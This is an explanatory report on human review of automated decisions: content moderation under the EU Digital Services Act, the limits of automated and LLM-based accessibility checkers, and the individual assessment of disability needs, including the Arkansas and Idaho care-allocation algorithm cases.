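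*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers only the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. It compares 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports for the same period. The table gives the precision and recall that five of the platforms reported for their automated moderation.

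| Platform | Precision | Recall | What the EU database shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | No fully automated decisions, although Meta's report describes extensive automation |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91% of decisions fully automated |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 99% of decisions partially automated, although its report describes mostly full automation |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | Almost no automation, although X made nearly all the decisions on the day the content appeared |
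| YouTube (user content) | 86.4% | 0.15% | 0.17 million decisions on its own initiative under its terms, against 30 million in its report |

If Facebook's precision figure is right, 40,000 of every million automatic removals are wrong. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100% while missing almost half of the violations, which can happen when violations are rare. If YouTube's recall figure is taken literally, its software missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violations in user content, yet YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements. The platforms are probably not all measuring the same thing, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking them.

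### What the software missed

In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Oversight Board, an expert body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes several mistakes involving automation. The Board chooses emblematic cases, so they illustrate kinds of error but not how common each kind is.

| Case | What the software did | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer symptoms, Brazil | A nudity classifier removed the picture from Instagram | The words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top, and Meta's exception for health education |
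| Cartoon of police violence, Colombia | A matching bank removed copies across the platform | The cartoon was a political protest, and a moderator had added it to the bank by mistake |
| Strike at Al-Shifa Hospital, Gaza | A classifier score led to the removal of the video and the rejection of the appeal | The public interest in footage of the strike |
| Post about transgender people, Poland | Automated systems failed to pick up the violation, and the post stayed up | A curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, a phrase about curtains that hang themselves, and the author's description of himself or herself as transphobic |

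After the breast cancer case, Meta improved its software's recognition of text in images. Over 30 days in early 2023, this sent human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed. In Colombia, 215 users appealed against the removal of the cartoon and 98% of them won. Meta's reviewers reversed these removals one at a time, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank that caused them until the Board took up the case.

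A matching bank can also leave out material that belongs in it. Meta added a fake nude image resembling an American public figure to a bank because the media had reported on the image. It did not add a similar image resembling an Indian public figure until the Board asked, because the media had not reported on that one. People who are not famous can rarely count on press coverage, so they may have to find and report each copy themselves.

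Overall figures can hide poor performance in smaller languages. Suppose 95% of a platform's automatic removals are in languages where its precision is 98%, and the other 5% are in Amharic, where its precision is 60%. The overall precision is 96%, but two in five of the Amharic removals are wrong. The EU therefore requires the largest platforms to report these figures for each official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Amharic is not an official EU language, so even complete reports would leave out its figures.

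Satire often repeats the words it mocks, so it can be mistaken for hate speech. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta began letting users explain in an appeal what they had meant by a post. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten of the users gave an explanation. Of those, a third said that the post was a joke and a fifth that it was meant to raise awareness. Some may have been making excuses, but their explanations give reviewers something specific to check.

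News reports also quote people whose words may break a rule. In 2023, a Pakistani news outlet posted a politician's speech calling for public officials, himself included, to be hanged. Meta's software flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement, and two moderators then reached opposite conclusions. Specialists found no violation, and the Oversight Board agreed in 2024. Human reviewers need to know the country's politics to judge such a post.

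A **reclaimed slur** is an insult that members of the targeted group use about themselves. In a short post, a reviewer cannot tell from the word alone whether the author is speaking as a member of the group or insulting it, so the reviewer needs to read the thread and the author's other posts. Platforms should not ask authors to prove their ethnicity or sexuality, because this would mean collecting sensitive data and would exclude people who prefer not to disclose this information. Reviewers can instead look at whom the author is addressing, how people replied and whether the author is quoting someone else.

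### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets software make the first decision, without requiring a person to approve each removal, and gives the user several ways to challenge it. The relevant duties apply whether a platform is enforcing the law or its own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms took 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own rules.

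Article 17 requires the platform to give the user a statement of reasons for each restriction, including account suspensions and reductions in a post's visibility. The European Commission says the statement must be clear and specific and must refer to the law or term that the user broke. It must also disclose any use of automation. For the graffiti photograph, "violates our community standards" would be too vague. If the notice said that software had read a racial insult in the image and applied the hate speech rule, the woman could respond to it.

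Platforms must also send these statements to the EU database without undue delay. In the second half of 2025, the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X, according to Trujillo and colleagues.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge about a removal, a suspension or a decision to leave up a post they reported. The platform must handle complaints in a timely, diligent, non-discriminatory and non-arbitrary way, and Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. A separate provision exempts micro and small companies. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission, in its preliminary findings, treats effective appeals as a core obligation and that shortfalls can lead to fines of up to 6% of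 global revenue.

Article 21 lets users take a moderation dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Most of these disputes are worth too little to take to court, the researcher Paddy Leerssen points out in an interview with Tech Policy Press. The bodies charge users little or nothing and guarantee human review, according to Appeals Centre Europe, which is one of them. Their decisions do not bind the platform, but it must engage with them in good faith.

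A dispute body under Article 21 can review a moderation decision only if the platform hands over the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. The centre reviewed the content in only 2,907 of these cases, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In another 7,378, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default.

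Disputes over account suspensions were the worst affected. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of them but received enough material to decide fewer than 150, of which it overturned about a third. Its decisions across all types of dispute took 65 days on average, which is a long time for people who sell their work through their accounts.

Articles 15 and 42 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) require platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. An implementing regulation names accuracy, precision and recall, and requires platforms to explain how they calculated them. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says very large platforms must report twice a year and others at least once a year.

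Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules do not define "accuracy". One platform may have people re-review a random sample of removals, while another may count every removal as correct unless someone successfully appealed it. The second method takes little work, and the reported accuracy rises when the platform grants fewer appeals. Comparing the numbers therefore requires checking each platform's explanation of its method.

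### Must a person decide every complaint?

Article 20(6) forbids platforms from deciding complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue on legal and practical grounds that this rule does not require a person to look at every complaint.

The legal part relies on the word "supervision", which could mean overseeing how a system handles complaints in general. Recital 58, part of the DSA's explanatory introduction, also says that complaint-handling systems should be subject to human review, but does not say that each complaint should be.

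YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. Even if users contest only a small fraction of these removals, Griffin and Stallman expect overworked moderators with strict quotas to approve what the software has already decided. They would prefer a smaller, better-paid group of experts to examine representative samples of decisions, find out what triggers wrong flags and use this to improve the software. But they think people who would lose their accounts completely should generally be able to communicate with a human reviewer.

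The rights-based reply begins with paragraph 6 of the same article. In the text published by Hannes Snellman, that paragraph refers to "the decisions" in paragraph 5, which are the platform's reasoned decisions about particular complaints. If software alone rejects the woman's complaint about her photograph, it is hard to see how an expert who examines other cases makes that decision less automated. A recital can help to interpret the article but cannot remove a duty that the article contains.

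The reply also concerns the purpose of a complaint, which is to protect the complainant's freedom of expression. European human rights law associates a non-arbitrary decision with an examination of the facts and convincing reasons. A better classifier next month will not give the woman either of these today. Since the DSA lets software make the first decision, the complaint may be her only chance to have a person consider the photograph. The user in the Al-Shifa case had no such chance, because software both removed the video and rejected the appeal.

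More recent figures make the objection about volume weaker than it looked in 2024. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard counts 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome at very large platforms in the second half of 2025. At two minutes each, human review would take about 1.5 million hours. If each moderator reviewed complaints for six hours a day over 125 working days, the platforms would need about 2,000 moderators in total. At ten minutes per complaint, they would need about 10,000, which is expensive but not impossible. Griffin and Stallman themselves put Facebook's moderation workforce alone at 15,000. The estimate leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes, and assumes that complaints arrive evenly and in languages the staff can read.

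The objection about quality is stronger. A two-minute review may be a formality, especially if the moderator sees the software's answer first. The Colombian cartoon case also shows that a platform can decide individual appeals correctly and still keep repeating the same mistake. This is a reason to examine patterns as well as individual complaints, but it does not show that software alone would decide the complaints better.

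A platform can satisfy both readings by having a person decide every complaint and sending the reversals to a team that looks for common causes. Complaints about identical copies of one cartoon may need only one careful decision, provided a person checks whether any user added a caption that changes the meaning. The platform might also set an alert to trigger when, for example, users win more than half of at least 20 appeals about the same matched image. In the Colombian case, such a rule would have prompted a check of the bank long before the 215th appeal.

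### Significant decisions under UK law

In the UK, data protection law may require human intervention even where a platform's own complaints process does not. The ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* advises platforms to examine each stage of moderation separately. A classifier that removes everything above a threshold makes solely automated decisions, but software that removes links on a list compiled by people may not, because people have already judged those links. Perceptual matching is closer to classification, since the software must estimate whether two files are similar enough.

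The ICO's example of a significant moderation decision is removing a video made by someone whose main income comes from videos. Removing the same video from a hobbyist's account might not qualify. The platform in the ICO's example has a way to identify which of its decisions have significant effects.

The ICO's examples remain useful, but in July 2026 it still told platforms on the same page to find an exception under the old Article 22, such as a contract or explicit consent. Articles 22A to 22D had replaced that article in February. A platform no longer needs such an exception unless the decision relies on sensitive data, but the Article 22C safeguards still apply.

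The ICO considers explicit consent unlikely to work for moderation that involves sensitive data, because users could not give it freely. A platform would normally have to meet one of the other conditions instead.

The UK's Online Safety Act separately requires services to let users complain about certain removals and suspensions. A platform can use the same process to comply with both this Act and data protection law, but it has to check that the process provides everything data protection law requires. A fully automated complaints process would not meet those requirements, because users could not reach a person.

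### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts. Users appeal against 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 6,000 of them. The reversal rate is 30%, but this describes only the 20,000 appeals. The 6,000 proven errors are 0.6% of all removals. If each appeal decision was correct, the true error rate depends on the 980,000 removals that nobody contested:

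| Share of uncontested removals that are wrong | Wrong removals in total | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 15,800 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 104,000 | 10.4% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 30% |

The appeals are consistent with every row of the table. People who know they broke a rule may be less likely to appeal, which would make errors more common among the appealed removals. But people also don't appeal because they missed the notice, cannot write in the required language or no longer care about the post, and some may fear a penalty. According to Maynard, very large platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them at YouTube.

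The published reversal rates have the same limits. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed internally since the DSA took effect. Maynard found an overall rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, with rates of 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes, receives weaker appeals or rejects more good ones.

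Appeals can still prove that a platform has missed a target. Suppose it promised that at most 0.5% of these removals would be wrong. The 6,000 reversals mean that at least 0.6% were wrong, so the platform broke its promise, even if the users who appealed were unrepresentative. Agarwal and colleagues show how to allow for reversals that did not correct real errors, such as posts restored out of goodwill. The conclusion holds if fewer than 1 − 5,000/6,000, or about 17%, of the reversals were of this kind.

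The platform must count only reversals of these million removals, not all reversals in the same month. It must also leave out cases where the appeal reviewer applied a different rule or had new evidence. For example, if the woman's explanation was not available the first time, the reversal in her case would not count as an error for this check, although from her point of view she was treated wrongly.

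An error rate below the target does not show that a platform's removals are accurate. If the platform had rejected half of the 6,000 successful appeals, its proven error rate would have fallen to 0.3% with no improvement in its removal decisions. The DSA does not require platforms to declare a target in advance, so outsiders often have nothing to compare the number of successful appeals with. Estimating the true error rate requires re-reviewing a random sample of removals, including uncontested ones.

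### Urgent and illegal material

Delays in reviewing some posts cause harm. A threat may precede an attack, and people can copy an intimate image within minutes. Platforms therefore need a rule for which posts to review first. According to the Oversight Board, Meta uses classifiers to prioritize posts based on the probability of a violation, its severity and how widely the post is spreading.

One simple way to rank posts for human review is to multiply the severity of the suspected violation, its probability and the post's hourly views. Suppose a platform gives spam a severity of 1 and a credible threat a severity of 100. A post that is 95% likely to be spam and gets 1,000 views an hour scores 950. A post that is only 30% likely to be a threat and gets 200 views an hour scores 6,000, so a moderator should see it first. The severity weights are judgements. Views are also a poor guide to the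 danger of a private message to one victim, so threats to a person's life may need their own queue.

A platform can hide a post while it waits for human review, but it should set a deadline for that review. Hiding a true report about an election for two days may do as much damage as removing it. If moderators miss the deadline, a manager should have to decide whether to restore the post or keep it hidden, and record why.

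Matching is the best way to handle known images of child sexual abuse. People have already identified the material, and another review would delay its removal and expose another moderator to it. New images, and images that only resemble known ones, need more care, particularly before the platform closes an account or reports someone to the police. A parent's photograph of a child's rash, for example, could lead to a serious false accusation. A trained specialist should check these cases urgently, following the legal rules on handling such material.

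EU rules on terrorist content generally require platforms to remove it within an hour of an order from a competent authority. The rules do not require automated tools, but platforms that use them need safeguards, particularly human oversight. The DSA gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content. Trujillo and colleagues report that Snapchat says people review all of these notices without automation. The low volume makes this feasible, since Snapchat reported only 407 actions resulting from such notices in the second half of 2025.

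Platforms may also remove posts on weaker evidence during an emergency. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence thresholds for removing violent and hateful content from Israel and Gaza. This caught more violations but also removed many posts that broke no rule, including the Al-Shifa video. A platform that lowers a threshold in a crisis can have people review the additional posts instead of removing them automatically. If it lacks the staff, it should at least set an end date for the lower threshold and have people decide appeals.

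### The harm to moderators

Human review can require moderators to spend whole shifts looking at beatings, sexual abuse and threats. Griffin and Stallman describe the work as repetitive and psychologically taxing, and often badly paid, closely monitored and outsourced to poorer countries. They note that the DSA relies on these workers but hardly regulates their pay, training or conditions.

Moderators' working conditions complicate the argument that human review respects users' dignity. If a moderator has 30 seconds for a complaint and cannot take a break after a disturbing video, the user gets little consideration and the moderator is harmed too. The employer can reduce these problems by allowing more time and offering psychological support, but some of the harm comes from the material itself.

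Software can reduce moderators' exposure to graphic content. Once people have judged a video, matching software can remove later copies without anyone watching them again. According to EMARKETER, Meta also considers AI better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content. But if software takes the easy cases, the remaining queue may contain a higher share of ambiguous and distressing ones. A moderator who used to see 20 violent videos among 300 posts might now see 60 among 100. Her employer would then have to lower her daily target, even though the platform has less for people to review overall.

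The review screen can also limit moderators' exposure to disturbing material by showing images small, blurred and in greyscale, and keeping the sound off until it is needed. Moderators should be able to stop viewing once they have seen enough to apply the rule, and to pass a case to a colleague without explaining why. They also need to be able to remove the blur, because it may hide a detail that distinguishes a news photograph from propaganda.

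Quality checks expose moderators to more disturbing material. If 5% of a moderator's 300 daily posts are seeded test cases from a violent queue, she sees up to 15 disturbing items a day that help no user directly. Requiring a second reviewer for every suspension doubles the number of people who see the evidence. A platform can use text or milder images for most seeds and reserve graphic ones for errors it cannot test otherwise. It can also divide re-reviews among several trained people and record how much disturbing material each has seen.

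## Reviewing accessibility determinations

Some accessibility determinations are about web pages, such as when a checker passes an unusable page, and others are about people, such as when a scoring tool denies a student extra exam time. Reviewers have to use the page in the first case and hear from the person in the second.

### What the guidelines require and what a checker tests

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Under the guidelines' four principles, people must be able to perceive, operate and understand content, and the content must work reliably with assistive technology such as screen readers. Each principle has success criteria, statements that are either true or false of a given page. The criteria have three levels (A, AA and AAA). Most organisations aim for AA, which includes everything at level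 A and has a total of 50 criteria in WCAG 2.1.

A checker such as Deque's axe-core loads a page in a browser and compares its code with a set of rules. One rule might look for images without a text description, and another for form fields without a label. A single accessibility criterion may need several rules, and some parts of it may not be covered by any rule. A result of "no faults found" therefore means only that the checker found none of the faults its rules cover.

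Software is better than people at checking **contrast**. Many visual impairments make faint text hard to read whatever its colour, as W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains, so the test compares brightness and largely ignores hue. The contrast ratio is:

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* shows how to calculate luminance from a colour's red, green and blue values.

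Suppose a council's parking permit form has grey text on a white background, with the grey set to 119 out of 255 for red, green and blue. Dividing by 255 gives 0.4667, and the conversion ((0.4667 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 gives a luminance of 0.1845. The contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or 4.48, which is below the minimum of 4.5, so the text fails. With a value of 118, the ratio is 4.54 and the text passes. Hardly anyone could see the difference between the two greys, but an automated checker can measure it on every page. Text over a photograph still needs human review, because the background changes from letter to letter.

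Image descriptions are harder to review. Under W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, an image needs a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose", and that purpose depends on the page. A photograph of the town hall may be decoration on a news page, where a screen reader should skip it. On a page about visiting the parking office, the same photograph may be there to show that the ramp is to the left of the steps. A checker can confirm that a description exists, but the code does not record why the editor chose the picture.

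The University of Wisconsin–Madison lists similar questions that automated testing cannot reliably answer, such as whether link text makes sense out of context, whether the reading order is logical and whether error messages are clear. Reading order matters especially in documents. A PDF with two columns may look fine while a screen reader reads straight across both. A scanned letter may contain no text for a screen reader to read.

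### How many barriers automated tools find

Published estimates of how much automated accessibility tools can detect range from about 13% to 71%, largely because they measure different things. Some measure the share of *criteria* a tool can test, and others the share of *issues* it finds. If contrast faults made up 300 of the 1,000 issues on a website, a tool that tested only contrast could find 30% of the issues while covering a single criterion.

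In *Coverage of web accessibility guidelines provided by automated checking tools*, Fischer, Lundell and Gamalielsson (2025) tested websites of Swedish public bodies and found that widely used checkers together covered only about one sixth of the accessibility criteria. They advise using several tools in parallel and building the tests into the systems where staff create pages, according to the University of Skövde's *Hundreds of thousands are excluded from public authorities websites*.

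*What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017) describes an early test by the UK's Government Digital Service of what share of accessibility barriers automated tools detect. The team built a page with 143 deliberate barriers and ran ten tools on it. The best tool found 41% of them, including those it only prompted someone to check by hand, and the worst found 17%. All ten together found 71%. They missed 42 barriers, including links distinguished from other text only by colour. The page was artificial and had no complex date pickers or tabbed panels, so results for a real service could be quite different.

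Deque reports a higher share for its own software in *Automated testing study identifies 57 percent of digital accessibility issues*. Deque argues that counting criteria underrates automated testing because some issues are much more common than others. That is a fair point about volume, but one button that does not work may matter more to a blind user than a hundred low-contrast captions.

The 57% also depends on which issues are counted. Roselli (2022), in *What Does X% of Issues Mean?*, reports an argument by Steve Faulkner, another accessibility specialist, that the figure falls to roughly 30% without criterion 4.1.1, which covers errors in a page's code. WCAG has since dropped this criterion. The calculation is rough because those issues should also be subtracted from the total.

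In *Automated WCAG Testing Is Grrreat* (2025), Roselli compared his own manual review with automated tools. He found almost seven and a half times as many issues as the best tool, whose count was about 13% of his. One reviewer's test cannot give a general rate, but it shows that the share of issues a tool finds on a particular page can be far below a vendor's average.

The distinction between faults and criteria matters to a reviewer because a council could correct every fault its checker reports and still have tested only a small part of the standard.

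### Language models as checkers

Language models can interpret the meaning of a page as well as its code, and newer systems let them press keys and open menus. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) assigned a separate agent to each of 40 criteria. They tested the agents on 24 pages from scholarly platforms, with 250 combinations of page and criterion. Expert audits had reported a problem in 78 of these combinations.

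| | axe-core | Model with a screenshot and page structure | Agents that operate the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported problems found | 36% | 67% | 86% |
| Precision | 90% | 61% | 56% |
| Findings to check (calculated) | About 31 | About 86 | About 120 |

The agents found about 39 more reported problems than axe-core, but a reviewer would have to check about 90 more findings to identify them. The agents were especially useful for keyboard problems, where they found nine of ten cases that both other methods had missed. Their precision may be higher than measured, because Mishra and colleagues treated a criterion as met whenever the audit report did not mention it, and some auditors may have left out real problems.

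*InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that made fewer false alarms. It gives a language model detailed instructions for each criterion and tools that move through the page by keyboard, show it in greyscale or reproduce what a screen reader would announce. On 197 elements from 54 real pages, the system found 79% of the errors with a precision of 93%, while the best existing checker based on a language model found 44% of the errors.

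The results behind that average varied widely between tasks. The system found nearly all the errors in image descriptions and link text, but only 53% of those in keyboard use and 50% of those in cues and feedback, such as error messages. The test covered ten criteria on saved copies of pages, without logins or a working server. A permit service that requires an account and a payment would be harder to test. Even with the best of these systems, a person has to go through the form with a keyboard.

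The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of checker. When Zhong and colleagues ran an existing checker with four different models, its share of false alarms varied by up to 26.5 percentage points, so a checker needs to be tested again when its model changes.

Models also write image descriptions. Aljedaani and Mollik (2026), in *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, reviewed 38 studies of models that generate content, find issues or repair them, and found that the evaluations often did not directly involve disabled users. Without these users, an evaluation may measure whether a description is accurate but not whether it is useful. For example, a model might describe the council's map as "a street map of a town centre with three coloured zones". That is correct, but a resident who relies on the description cannot tell whether her street is in a permit zone.

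This description could be harder to catch than the single word "map" because it sounds complete. Editors can reduce the risk by writing down what people need to learn from the image before reading the model's draft. For the parking map, they would write "which streets each permit covers", and could then easily see that the draft leaves this out.

### W3C's method for evaluating a website

W3C's position is that human judgement is required. According to W3C's *Selecting Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools*, tools "can not determine accessibility, they can only assist in doing so". Its working group on the guidelines set out a full procedure in July 2026 in W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0*. The procedure is guidance and adds nothing to the requirements of WCAG itself. It has five steps:

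1. **Define the scope.** The evaluator lists what belongs to the service and chooses the target level, along with the browsers and assistive technologies that the service has to work with. A council cannot leave out its payment page because another company runs it.
2. **Explore the service.** The evaluator identifies the common pages, the essential tasks and the different kinds of content.
3. **Choose a sample.** It has to represent all of these, plus a random selection equal to 10% of that structured sample. If the sample includes one page of a process, it must include the whole process.
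4. **Evaluate the sample.** The evaluator checks each page against the criteria and completes each process, including what happens when the user makes a mistake.
5. **Report the findings.** The report gives the scope, the sample and at least one example of each failed criterion.

An evaluator with a structured sample of 80 pages adds eight randomly chosen pages. If those eight contain a kind of content or fault that the structured sample lacks, the structured sample was too narrow and the evaluator has to extend it. Eight pages are far too few to estimate an error rate. W3C also does not accept a claim that a whole website conforms when the evaluator has tested only a sample.

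**Keyboard testing** needs no special equipment. The tester tries to finish the task without a mouse, using the Tab, Enter, arrow and Escape keys. She should be able to see where she is on the page, reach each control in a sensible order, and get out of any menu she opens. **Screen reader testing** takes more practice. The tester listens to the headings, labels and descriptions with the screen off or out of sight, because someone who can see a map may not notice how little its description conveys.

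W3C strongly recommends, but does not require, involving disabled people, who often find barriers that experts miss. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which blind users met problems that the guidelines do not cover. Participants should get a realistic task, such as "renew your permit for this address", and payment for their time. One experienced screen reader user cannot represent a beginner, let alone someone who uses voice control or has a cognitive disability. Expert evaluation is still needed alongside user tests, because five people could all complete a form that fails several criteria.

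A full evaluation of every page is rarely affordable. *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* describes a shorter version used by the UK government's monitoring team. Auditors run axe on a small selection of pages, chosen to include forms and PDFs, and then check by hand for common problems. The team warns that this does not find every issue. A council could use the short version for news pages and the full procedure for essential services.

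### A page that passes every automated check

In this invented case, the council has corrected the faint text and missing label that its checker found on the parking permit form, and the checker now reports no faults. Before publishing the form, the council asks a blind resident to apply for a permit with her screen reader while an accessibility specialist watches and records any problems.

| Part of the form | Why the checker passes it | What happens to the resident | Criterion and repair |
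|---|---|---|---|
| Map of permit zones | The image has a description | She hears "map" and cannot find out whether her street is included | 1.1.1. Add a list of the streets in each zone |
| Calendar for the start date | Every button has a name | She opens it and can move between days, but no key takes her back to the form | 2.1.2. Let Escape close the calendar |
| Message about a missing registration number | The message did not exist when the checker scanned the page | It appears in red at the top, but the screen reader does not announce it, so she thinks the application has gone through | 4.1.3. Mark up the message so that screen readers announce it |

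The specialist had to restart the browser to get the resident past the calendar, so the resident would never have reached the third problem without help. A better description of the map would be useful, but the calendar should be fixed first because it stops her from applying at all.

The checker's report was correct for every rule it tested, but the council would have been wrong to read it as a decision that residents could use the page. The specialist should record the browser and screen reader, the steps taken and the result, so that the developers can reproduce each fault. After the repairs, someone has to go through the whole form again, because a new calendar can bring new problems. If the council has to open the service before the repairs are made, it should offer residents another way to apply, such as by telephone, and set a date for the repairs.

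Reviewers also need the authority to overrule a reported fault. For instance, a checker may flag the pale text on a button that is inactive until the user fills in the form, although the contrast rule exempts inactive controls. If the developers darken the text to clear the flag, sighted users may not realize that the button does not work yet.

### The order against accessiBe

Some companies sell software that they say will make a website accessible without anyone repairing its code. One of them, accessiBe, claimed that its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website comply with WCAG. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. It also alleged that the company had presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions.

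The FTC finalized its order in April 2025. The company must pay $1 million and may not claim that its automated products can make any website compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. The company must also tell customers about certain limits of the products before they pay, according to the FTC's letters to commenters.

The order settles allegations about advertising. It does not ban such plug-ins or require anyone to test websites by hand. It is mainly useful to a council as a reason to ask suppliers what evidence they have: which pages they tested, against which criteria, and who used the pages with a screen reader. Buying a plug-in does not transfer the council's legal duties to the supplier.

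### What the law requires, and by when

In the United States, a 2024 rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires state and local governments to make their web content and mobile apps meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, with some exceptions. The rule covers public universities, including their student portals, online forms and course materials (Campus Technology, *DOJ Extends Deadline for ADA Title II Compliance*, 2026).

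The first deadline for meeting the technical standard was 24 April 2026. Four days before that, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the date to 26 April 2027 for governments with a population of 50,000 or more. Smaller governments and special districts, such as water authorities, have until 26 April 2028. The extension applies only to the technical standard. The ADA's general ban on disability discrimination already applies, so a blind student who cannot register for a course online can complain now.

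The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers products such as computers and payment terminals, and services such as online shops, consumer banking, e-books and passenger transport. Very small companies that provide services are exempt, and some contracts and equipment from before that date have longer transition periods. A council's permit form usually falls instead under the Web Accessibility Directive, which covers public bodies' websites in the EU, or under similar UK regulations from 2018.

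The Title II rule and the European Accessibility Act both regulate the result, and neither requires an organisation to test with disabled people or to test each page manually. The European law also requires service providers to document how their services meet its requirements. An organisation cannot know from a checker alone that it has achieved the result, because no checker covers all the criteria. If it skips manual testing, it risks first learning of a problem with its form from a customer's complaint.

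### Individual assessment

A determination about a person needs an individual assessment of how that person's condition affects a particular task in a particular setting. A diagnosis is not enough, because two students with dyslexia may need different things in the same exam, and one student may need extra time for an essay paper but not for an oral exam.

Several laws make the individual's circumstances part of accessibility decisions. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, employers and universities must make reasonable adjustments where their usual arrangements put a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage. In England, the Care Act 2014 requires councils to involve adults in assessing their own care needs. US regulations under the ADA describe an informal, interactive process between employer and employee to find a suitable accommodation. Private testing companies in the US must give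 considerable weight to adjustments an applicant has previously received in similar situations.

Software can help prepare an accessibility determination by collecting documents, finding earlier adjustments or pointing out a missing page. It is much less suited to refusing a request, because forms often don't ask for the facts that decide the case. The UK and EU also limit automated decisions that use health data, and some model providers' terms require human review.

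The reviewer should speak to the applicant before any refusal or partial grant, and should ask about:

- the part of the task that causes difficulty, and what happens when the applicant attempts it;
- how much the condition varies, and what a bad day is like;
- what the applicant has already tried, and why it did or did not work;
- help that hides the difficulty, such as a colleague who lifts the boxes or a mother who gets up twice a night;
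- what the applicant proposes, and whether another solution would work as well;
- anything in the file that is wrong or out of date.

The question about hidden help matters most in decisions about care hours. A person who answers "yes" to "Can you wash yourself?" may mean he can do it in 50 minutes, with pain, when his daughter is in the house. The software records a "yes" and allocates no time for washing.

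In a workplace, the reviewer also has to understand the job. Suppose software recommends a special office chair for every employee with back pain, and one of them is a delivery driver. She may need a different van seat, shorter routes or help with loading. Her employer can choose between effective solutions and does not have to accept her first suggestion, but it can only judge which ones would work by asking her what happens on a normal day.

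The reviewer's conversation with the applicant has to be accessible. A deaf applicant may need an interpreter, and someone with severe anxiety may prefer to answer in writing. If an applicant does not respond to a phone call, the reviewer should find out why before treating the silence as a lack of evidence.

### Care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled or older person received under a programme of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. After that, nurses still visited people and asked them more than 200 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to place each person in a group with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

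The nurse could not change the result, so she was not meaningfully reviewing it. The categories also distorted her observations. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who represented people whose hours the state had cut, has described an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because his foot was missing.

The litigation revealed that the supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes-related problems. The supplier had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. A nurse reviewing one file at a time would have had little chance of finding either error, because each person's result looked like an ordinary score.

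The courts faulted Arkansas for how it explained and adopted its algorithm for setting care hours, but they did not rule that algorithms must never allocate care. In 2016, a federal judge found that the state had not adequately explained the cuts in hours to the people affected. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that protected several of them. In 2018, a lower court struck down the algorithm because the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it, and the state had to find another method of setting hours.

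Idaho used a formula to set annual budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. When people asked why their budgets had fallen, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court ordered disclosure, and experts could then examine how the state had built the formula. The state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records as incomplete or implausible and based the formula on the rest.

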